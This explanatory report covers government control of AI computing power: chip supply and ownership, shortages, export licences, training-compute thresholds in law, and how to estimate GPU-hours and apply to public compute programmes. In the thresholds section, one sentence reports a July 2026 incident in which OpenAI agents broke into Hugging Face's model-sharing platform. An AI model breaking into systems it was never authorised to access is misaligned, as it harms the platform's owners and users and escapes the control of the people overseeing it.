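# How AI developers negotiate with governments for access to scarce computing power

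## What computing power is and why governments control access to it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word also covers the chips that supply it. Most AI developers buy or rent compute from private firms, but governments control several of the ways to get it. They own some of the largest supercomputers, license exports of the most powerful chips, and decide who may build a data centre and connect it to the grid. Chips are scarce in late 2026, so these decisions matter more to developers, and officials can ask for something in return.

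### Chips, clusters and data centres

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the adjusted numbers to answer requests. Both jobs consist mainly of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another, so a processor that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first developed to draw images on screens, work this way, and researchers began training AI on them around 2010 to 2012. People now use "GPU" loosely to mean any AI chip, including some that are not used for graphics.

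A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, which they write as powers of ten because the totals are so large. For example, 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

No single chip can train a leading model in a useful time, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster, with links fast enough for all of them to work on one job. They house the cluster in a data centre, an industrial building with its own cooling and heavy power supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that has become the usual standard for comparison. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

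The same cluster of 20,000 H100s would take a little under four months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, but real clusters reach about half of their theoretical speed; *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts the range at 45 to 55%. The cluster therefore performs about 10^19 operations a second and would need about 10^7 seconds for the run.

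Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them into "H100-equivalents". The world's stock had passed 15 million of these by January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips, depend on other firms for the parts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the logic wafers that do the calculating. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the logic quickly. TSMC then joins logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC itself relies on extreme ultraviolet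 lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI estimates from sales and financial data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also finds that Google held the most, largely in chips of its own design.

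Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers. Its median estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 6 million, well under half of the world's stock. Because leading developers often rent their hardware, a government that wants to influence what they do with it may have to deal with the cloud provider.

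### Why compute is scarce in late 2026

The shortage has moved along the supply chain. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the tightest stage, and the four big American designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC has since expanded, and the research firm TrendForce expects the gap between packaging supply and demand to narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, by techsoda, takes this forecast as a sign that the old bottleneck is easing. But *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, July 2026) described both packaging and TSMC's most advanced production lines as tight, with orders spilling over to other manufacturers.

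Memory is now the worse problem. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), up from 141 on the older H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four designers spent on chip components. Three companies produce more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a new factory at $15–20 billion and the wait at several years. SK Hynix, the leading HBM producer, has reportedly sold its whole 2026 output. CSIS also cites reports that OpenAI secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of global output.

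According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, SK Hynix's planned plants will not ease the memory chip shortage before late 2027 at the earliest. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Memory sellers gain when buyers fear a shortage, so the later date deserves some caution, but both forecasts agree that supply will be tight in 2027.

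Large buyers are responding by reserving supply years ahead. In October 2026, Nvidia committed billions of dollars to six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts for capacity that arrives from 2027 through 2028, according to Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Such deals leave less for buyers who order later and in smaller quantities, as most universities, start-ups and governments do.

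Demand for computing power keeps growing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI estimates worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Electricity is the remaining constraint. Epoch AI notes that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips because of overheads in the servers and the building. In some regions, the grid cannot connect large data centres quickly.

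### Three permissions a developer may need

A developer may need a government's consent at three points, and the routes differ in who decides and what they hand over.

The first is time on a public machine. Public compute programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the European joint undertaking EuroHPC and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) give researchers, and sometimes companies, free or subsidised use of AI chips. They usually measure this use in GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour). The developer doesn't own the chips and loses access when the grant runs out.

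An export licence is permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the export control rules, the latest of which dates from November 2026. The seller normally applies for the licence, so a foreign developer depends on a negotiation it may not be part of.

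Anyone who wants to build a data centre needs a site with power, which requires planning consent, a grid connection and often public money. A university group may need only GPU-hours. A company that wants to fill a new data centre outside the United States with American chips may need both a licence from Washington and a site from its host government, and the two governments set their timetables without regard to each other.

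### The argument for compute as a policy lever

Governments could try to steer AI through other inputs, such as data, algorithms or skilled people. The case for concentrating on compute comes in its standard form from Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 that included researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Cambridge. They credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to point to the role of compute. Their own contribution was to explain why the lever should work, by way of four properties that chips have and other inputs mostly lack. They rated each input, and also the trained model that comes out at the end:

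| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements come from people who favour the approach, some of whom worked for a company it would regulate. Each judgement can be compared with a case.

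**Detectability** means that outsiders can notice large amounts of compute, because clusters fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. Epoch AI relies partly on power use to estimate how much compute developers have. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the power consumption of each chip generation to convert the last figure into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. The range for Google DeepMind, which shares its parent's machines, is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI volunteered its figures, which someone hiding a cluster would not do. Sastry and colleagues concede that a data centre could sit underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run in it.

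**Excludability** means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two people cannot use the same processing time at once, whereas any number can copy a published algorithm. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. By contrast, new US export controls effectively closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), after Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone. By the second half of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, the four American designers were consuming nearly all of the world's HBM supply.

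**Quantifiability** means that officials can set a numerical limit and check whether someone has exceeded it. US policy on licences for Nvidia's H200, for example, requires evidence that exports to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to test that claim by converting the chips in a proposed sale into the memory, packaging and logic wafers they use. The result can then be compared with world supply, a calculation no one could do for talent.

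**Supply chain concentration** lets a government influence a whole industry through a few firms. Some memory customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines from ASML. Even these buyers still depend on both companies and, in effect, on the governments with authority over them.

The table also shows why Sastry and colleagues favor acting before a model exists. A finished model scores low on detectability because thieves can copy it, developers can publish it, and a single copy runs on relatively few chips. The researchers argue that rules on the use of AI will always miss some users, and that the need for chips makes training the last stage with few enough parties to watch.

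### What governments want from it

Sastry and colleagues say that control of computing power lets a government see who is building what, shift resources towards some projects, and enforce rules. Governments use these powers for at least five purposes, which sometimes conflict.

National security is the most obvious reason governments control access to computing power. They use export controls, such as the HBM restrictions on China, to keep the best chips from a rival's military and intelligence services. The H200 condition is also part of an export control, but it serves industrial policy by protecting American buyers' place in the queue. Governments also support industrial growth directly, as with the US CHIPS Act money for SK Hynix's planned American facilities. But helping AI companies get chips currently conflicts with helping other industries get memory. In June 2026 US trade associations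 for telecommunications, carmakers, medical device manufacturers and retailers urged the Trump administration to act on the memory shortage, because demand from AI data centres was raising their costs.

Governments usually justify public supercomputers by the research they make possible. Without them, work on large models would stay with the few companies that can afford it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites the BigScience workshop, an open collaboration that used publicly granted supercomputer time to produce an openly licensed language model.

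Sovereignty, the wish to depend less on foreign suppliers, has become more prominent. International meetings on AI have shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Buying chips only partly reduces this dependence. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works, points out that the owner of a facility may still depend on a supplier's software, updates, security practices and prices. A government that negotiates for a national data centre can therefore still find it hard to change suppliers. An agency that wants to leave its cloud provider, for example, may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets and retrain staff.

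The last purpose is AI safety, which means keeping developers from building dangerous systems carelessly, or slowing development until people understand it better. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every GPU-hour by use and publish the totals. In their illustration, research to make models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. No government requires this, but several have safety requirements that depend on the size of a training run.

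### Training-compute thresholds in law

A training-compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a model, or its developer, falls under extra duties. Developers may still train models of any size if they meet these duties.

As of October 2026, the European Union sets its regulatory threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). Illinois followed with a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as the third in an apparently coordinated set of laws, and the only one to require independent audits of safety practices. An August comparison by KPMG puts the threshold in all three state laws at more than 10^26 operations. Their central requirement is that developers publish a framework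 for managing catastrophic risks.

California and New York count the computing power used for fine-tuning and other later modifications toward their thresholds, as well as that used for the first training run, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Both states define a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

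Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a Trump administration order on a voluntary regime for frontier models set no figure, leaving it to the director of the National Security Agency. The law firm wrote in July that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Those projections assume that better models keep needing bigger training runs. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese-language news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone can miss capable models,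 and that relying on it had left outside regulation the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models, which McCandlish expects to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals'.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. He said on 30 November that it is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, and that it would raise costs for smaller developers to the benefit of rich ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded to a similar charge in August, telling Fortune (2026) that many of the rules the company favours exempt firms below a certain revenue or training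 budget. If a federal law kept such an exemption, most of Sacks's objection would no longer apply. Without one, his complaint would be fair, since the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier can complete a 10^25 run in less than two weeks.

### Objections and replies

#### More efficient algorithms

Anthropic's disclosure matters for chip controls as well as thresholds. If developers can reach the frontier with modest training runs, controlling chips may have little effect. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that reaching a given level of performance takes fewer operations each year. They argued that this helps every developer match last year's models, but that the few with the most compute will still build the most capable ones, as long as adding compute keeps improving performance.

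That answer now needs amending because some of Anthropic's frontier models did not need a record-sized training run, and McCandlish attributes much recent progress to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news very bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since unmonitored clusters might now be big enough to matter. A commenter replied that the claim covered "most" models, not all, and that Anthropic's largest may well have used more computing power.

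More efficient training seriously weakens thresholds on single training runs, but it does somewhat less damage to control over access to chips, because discovering efficient methods seems to take a very large amount of computing power. Anthropic had access to the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. Computing power on that scale is still easy to detect and hard to acquire. Controlling access to chips is less effective once a method has been discovered, because the method can leak.

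Greater efficiency has not eased the shortage either. Litowitz and colleagues report that the price of a fixed level of performance fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2021 and late 2024. They argue that cheaper AI raised total demand, as efficient steam engines raised the demand for coal, and point to the low-cost model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They do little to measure the effect, but OpenAI's computing fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025.

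Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Writing on Anthropic's behalf, Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding.

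#### Rival chip supply

Controls give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry and buyers everywhere a reason to look for other suppliers. Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach. Some of this diversification has already happened. In 2024 they cited Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design as over 90%. By the end of 2025, Google owned the most AI compute, mostly in its own chips.

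Google's chips use the same scarce memory and TSMC packaging as Nvidia's, so new chip designers have done little to reduce dependence on suppliers further up the chain. A Chinese alternative would have to replace those suppliers too, and lithography machines of the kind ASML sells took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But Chinese memory producers are investing heavily, and CSIS counts them among the sources of future supply. The difficulty of replacing these suppliers therefore delays a Chinese alternative by years but doesn't rule one out. The length of the delay is uncertain, and each tightening of export rules gives China more reason to shorten it.

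#### From training to running models

The 2024 argument relied on training, which requires thousands of linked chips for months. Much of the compute now goes to other uses. Running models took an estimated 60 to 70% of AI electricity in 2024, up from about a third in 2023, according to Litowitz and colleagues. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, after using a larger share for research in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

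This objection holds for small users. No policy on compute can reach someone with a downloaded model and a few chips, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. But serving millions of people, or running many thousands of agents, takes data centres full of chips, and five companies own most of those. A government can still see and limit computing on this scale, but it now has to check what the chips are doing, which is harder than checking how long a single run lasted. Dean and Larsen propose a logging scheme for this purpose. They concede that the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, and estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

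#### Power in the hands of whoever allocates

If compute is as effective a lever as its advocates believe, whoever controls it has a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may capture the regulator, that records of who computes what would attract spies, and that a government could use the tools for governing compute to suppress dissent. The safeguards they propose include leaving small-scale computing alone, imposing controls in advance only where the danger justifies them, periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology, and giving those affected procedural protection.

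Five companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute and decide who rents it, so defenders of government control can argue that access would be restricted without it too. A public programme that gives computing time to universities spreads access a little, whereas an export licence tends to narrow it by letting an official veto the seller's choice of customer. The two policies should therefore be justified separately.

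Garrido-Merchán suggests a third arrangement, in which the users of a shared resource help write its rules, as in the fisheries and irrigation districts that the economist Elinor Ostrom studied. Ostrom found that lasting institutions of this kind had, among other features, monitors who answered to the users and cheap ways to settle disputes. Tran's test is similar and easier to apply to an existing scheme. A scheme passes if evidence that a decision was wrong reaches someone with the authority to change it, and if a practical alternative is still available.

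## Estimating how much compute to ask for and choosing where to ask

A developer asking a government for computing power has to say how much it needs, and that amount rules out many of the places it could ask. For a public programme, this means estimating how many GPU-hours the planned model will need. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but the inputs are harder to get right, and a bad guess can easily double the estimate.

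### From a planned model to GPU-hours

The estimate starts with the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the tokens it will learn from. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the standard formula for transformers, the design behind most language models:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so only those parameters count.

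The next step divides the total by the speed of the chips:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips lose much of that capacity waiting for data and for one another, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests aiming for more than 40% of the peak. At 40%, one chip performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour.

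Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 29,500 GPU-hours. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 4.4 million GPU-hours.

The 40% is the least certain number here. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56% on H100s, while *EngGPT2* (2026) averaged 21% on older A100 chips, with a best stretch of 31%. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss public project, reports 20 to 33% for its 70-billion-parameter model, on chips that the supercomputing centre had capped below full power. The 7-billion-parameter model would take 59,000 GPU-hours at 20% and 21,000 at 56%.

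The first Apertus model is a check on the larger estimate because it also had 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. *Apertus* (2025) puts the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours, which works out at 32% of peak. That figure excludes failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. With these overheads included, the team thought a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which is twice what the formula gives at 40% of peak.

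### A margin for everything except the final run

The formula covers a single successful run. Most of a project's compute can go to work before that run, and published accounts differ widely on how much.

At the low end, *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), an image-generation project, used 1.1 million GPU-hours in all, about 1.5 times what its main reported experiments took. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the final runs for the Olmo 3 language models took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took another 6.85 million, so the total was 5.6 times the final runs. The developers also used 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip to generate training data.

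*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) explains some of this variation using the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Developing Moshi's fairly standard language model took about 6.5 times as much compute as its final training run. The ratio was about 40 for the main speech model, where the researchers were trying something new. Design and tuning took 71% of the total compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and final training less than 4%. In a separate breakdown, evaluation during training used 7% of the total.

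A team that repeats a published recipe might therefore multiply the GPU-hours for the training run alone by 1.5, and a team that designs its own language model might multiply them by about six. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the request would be somewhere between 44,000 and 177,000 GPU-hours. Early experiments often use small models that fit on a team's own machines, and those hours don't belong in the request. It also helps to list the extra hours item by item, because an unexplained multiplier looks like padding.

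### Running a model, and fitting it in memory

Running a model skips the backward pass, so the arithmetic falls to 2 × parameters × tokens. This formula gives a tolerable estimate of the chip time needed to read text but a poor one for writing it. To write each new token, the chip has to fetch every parameter from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each requires moving 140 gigabytes per token. An A100's memory moves 2 terabytes a second, which allows about 14 tokens a second for a single request, compared with more than 2,000 at the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Serving many requests together recovers much of the lost speed because they share each fetch, but how much depends on the software and the length of the texts.

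For this kind of work, a measured speed is much safer than a theoretical one:

GPU-hours = tokens ÷ (measured tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

For example, generating a billion tokens at 500 tokens a second per GPU takes about 560 GPU-hours. The same caution applies to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores. *EngGPT2* attributes the low chip use in its later training stages partly to generating these answers.

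The memory a job needs sets a minimum number of chips, however long the job runs. NAIRR's *GPU Estimate*, a guide for applicants to the American programme, recommends allowing 40 gigabytes per billion parameters for training. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 280 gigabytes, or at least four chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 such chips. Running a model takes far less memory, about 2 gigabytes per billion parameters plus 1 gigabyte per thousand tokens of context and some overhead.

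### What the public ceilings allow

The UK's AIRR has two small routes that accept applications all year. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists limits of 10,000 GPU-hours for Gateway, which is open to researchers and first-time users, and 20,000 for Rapid Access, which is for small and medium-sized firms. Both awards last three months. The larger *AI open access call*, which closed on 17 July 2026, offered 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months.

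The 7-billion-parameter model needs 29,500 GPU-hours, which is too many for Rapid Access and too few for the open call, even with a margin of 1.5. The team could cut the training data to about 680 billion tokens, which would reduce the run to 20,000 GPU-hours before any margin, or add enough development work to the project to pass 50,000.

EuroHPC has no such gap for small AI firms. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, and larger requests go through the Large Scale route. The 7-billion-parameter run alone fits the Fast Lane if the GPUs run at 40% of peak speed but not at 20%, so a firm that has never measured its training speed can't be sure which route to apply through.

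Training the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three times the UK open call's maximum award of 1.4 million GPU-hours, and over half of the call's total budget of 8 million. Spread over a year, the maximum award would keep about 160 chips busy, and at that pace the run would take more than three years. An organisation could submit as many applications as it liked, but reviewers judged each one separately and the organisers could draw lots among good ones, so nobody could count on winning the four awards needed. Isambard-AI could finish the run in 34 days if the government gave the project all 5,448 of its chips.

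The European Large Scale call offers slightly less compute on the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5 than the bare run needs. The terms, as reproduced on the grants-listing site Granted, allow up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours per proposal, which would be enough, but they also limit use to 339,000 GPU-hours a month. Over the longest award, twelve months, that comes to 4.07 million. The listing also carries a notice that MareNostrum was closed to new awards because of high demand.

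Projects of this size usually need a special arrangement. The winner of the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, for example, receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) counted 30,324 GPUs in operation that January. If the 2.5% refers to the number of GPUs, the winner would receive up to about 6.6 million GPU-hours, though many of those GPUs are slower than an H100. Apertus was part of a Swiss national initiative, and the supercomputing centre temporarily moved extra machines to the project so that it could meet its release deadline.

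### Comparing the routes

Size is only one consideration in choosing where to ask. The table compares the routes as of early December 2026. Its UK entries also draw on *Procurement* by Sovereign AI, the government's fund for AI start-ups, and on the *Cloud access call*. The European entries also draw on EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) and its answers to common questions.

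| Route | Size | Speed | Cost to the developer | Who is eligible | Duties to publish | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research time | UK: up to 1.4 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC: small awards up to several million | EuroHPC: 2 working days for the smallest awards, up to a month after the cut-off for science | Compute is free; in the UK open call, smaller firms fund 30–65% of project costs | UK researchers and firms; researchers and small AI firms in EuroHPC's eligible countries | EuroHPC: acknowledge the machine, join publicity events, file a final report | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) with BIST; EuroHPC JU |
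| Start-up and national-model schemes | UK: up to 1 million GPU-hours. EU: up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity | Occasional rounds; the 2026 ones have closed | Compute comes as an award; staff and data are extra | UK: start-ups with substantial AI research in the country | UK: none listed, but firms undergo due diligence | Sovereign AI; EuroHPC JU with the European Commission |
| Subsidised cloud | UK pilot: up to £400,000 of credit | One-week window in July 2026, start planned for August | Free up to the limit | UK-registered small and medium-sized firms | Surveys and interviews | BIST |
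| Imported chips | Whatever the licence and the supplier allow | Licence review, then the delivery queue | Full price, plus housing and power | Buyers, countries and uses that the export rules permit | Depends on the licence | BIS, for American chips |
| Own data centre | As large as the site, power and money allow | Usually years | Full cost, less any public funding | Firms or consortia with finance and a site | Depends on the funding contract | Planning authorities, grid operators and public funders |

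A company's size affects both where it can apply and what it pays. EuroHPC's industrial routes are free for small and medium-sized AI firms, but other industrial users pay for their time, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Nationality matters less than the programmes' names suggest. British researchers, for example, can apply for EU time on EuroHPC machines dating from before 2020.

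Cloud credit is harder to compare with a grant of GPU-hours because it comes in pounds, so the compute it buys depends on the price. If a GPU-hour costs £2.50, £400,000 buys 160,000 of them, enough for the 7-billion-parameter model with a fivefold margin.

Start-up schemes offer more time, but competition is strong. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI could not supply that much even by running nonstop for a year.

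Importing chips and building a data centre make sense only for a developer with steady demand, since both require money up front and neither will help with a run planned for next spring. Both avoid the ceilings, and a government may become a customer. Under EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026), public bodies will buy computing time from the very large sites they select.

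### Common errors, and a test run to catch them

Many bad estimates start from a chip's advertised speed. Nvidia's B300 has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second, more than twice the H100's. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that steady training on B300s ran at 21% of peak, or about 470 trillion operations a second per chip, while *Deep Ignorance* reports 558 trillion per H100. The two projects trained different models, so these figures don't show which chip is faster, but an applicant who assumed the B300 would halve the hours needed could run out of time partway through training.

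Copying another project's total GPU-hours is risky because the figure may leave out some of the work or come from a different chip. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours behind its released model and states that they exclude tests, discarded runs and retries. The main training stage in *EngGPT2* took 235,000 GPU-hours, but on A100s, whose peak speed is less than a third of the H100's. H100s running at the same share of their peak would need about 74,000 GPU-hours.

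Applicants can also request the wrong amount of compute by confusing units. EuroHPC's science route measures compute in node-hours, and a node is a server that usually holds several GPUs. If each node has four GPUs, an applicant who enters GPU-hours by mistake asks for four times as much as they need.

A short benchmark run replaces most of these guesses with a measurement. Gateway exists partly for this purpose, and in *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), EuroHPC JU promises small firms and new users a decision within two working days. The team runs the real model with its real settings, waits for the speed to settle, records tokens per second per GPU, and then repeats the test on more chips. One hour each on 8, 32, 128 and 512 GPUs uses 680 GPU-hours, a small part of a Gateway award, if the operator will lend that many chips at once. Dividing the planned tokens by the measured speed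 gives the GPU time needed, without guessing what share of peak speed the chips will reach.

For Apertus, scaling tests give a much closer estimate than the formula. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports about 723 tokens a second per GPU in these tests. At that rate, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours. The main run used 6 million, whereas the formula predicts 4.4 million.

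Tests on a few chips can overstate efficiency and can miss some faults. When Coles and colleagues spread the same job over 4,096 GPUs, efficiency fell to around 80%. One software defect caused only occasional start-up crashes in small tests, which the engineers struggled to reproduce, but it made failure almost certain at full scale.

Each stage of training needs its own benchmark because speeds differ between stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% of peak speed for its main stage but 13.7% for a later stage with longer texts, where the same amount of computation took about 50% longer. Restarts also lowered the main stage's average to 18%, which added about a sixth to its hours. A benchmark of an hour or two will miss the time lost to restarts, so the applicant has to add it to the estimate separately.

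The measurements can also strengthen the application. The UK open call scored applicants on their previous use of GPUs and on whether their research depended on having more. A team that wants several hundred thousand GPU-hours can use a Gateway award to show both, but it has to apply for that award a few months earlier.

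## Applying for time on public computers

An application for public computing time is much shorter than a research grant proposal, but officials are stricter about its form. The full American request runs to three pages, and a single web link can disqualify a British one. Reviewers mostly check that the work fits the programme's purpose and that the team is ready to use the machine at once. Countries differ more in whom they exclude and how much a company must spend to qualify for free hours than in what reviewers check.

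The table below gives the timing of each route as of early December 2026. The timings for the UK's two standing routes come from the funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* covers Gateway, and its notice of the same name covers Rapid Access. The European timings come from LUMI and EuroHPC JU. The American timings date from September 2025 and come from *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a briefing for applicants.

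| Route | When to apply | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Any time; awards every two weeks | About a month |
| UK Rapid Access | Any time; weekly review | At most two weeks |
| UK AI open access call | Closed 17 July 2026 | Earliest start 24 August |
| UK cloud pilot | 17 to 24 July 2026 only | Start planned for August |
| EU Playground | Any time | Two working days |
| EU Fast Lane | Any time | Four working days for approval |
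| EU Large Scale | Several cut-off dates | Depends on the cut-off |
| EU science call | Six cut-off dates in 2026, the last on 11 December | Up to a month after the cut-off |
| US NAIRR Start-Up | Any time | Two weeks |
| US NAIRR full request | Any time; monthly review | Up to three months, then one to three weeks of set-up |

### The UK's four routes

All AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Applicants fill in a form on the AIRRPortal website and upload documents that follow a template. Assessors score only the answers to questions about the project. The remaining paperwork covers costs, earlier subsidies and "trusted research", UKRI's name for its checks on collaborators and security.

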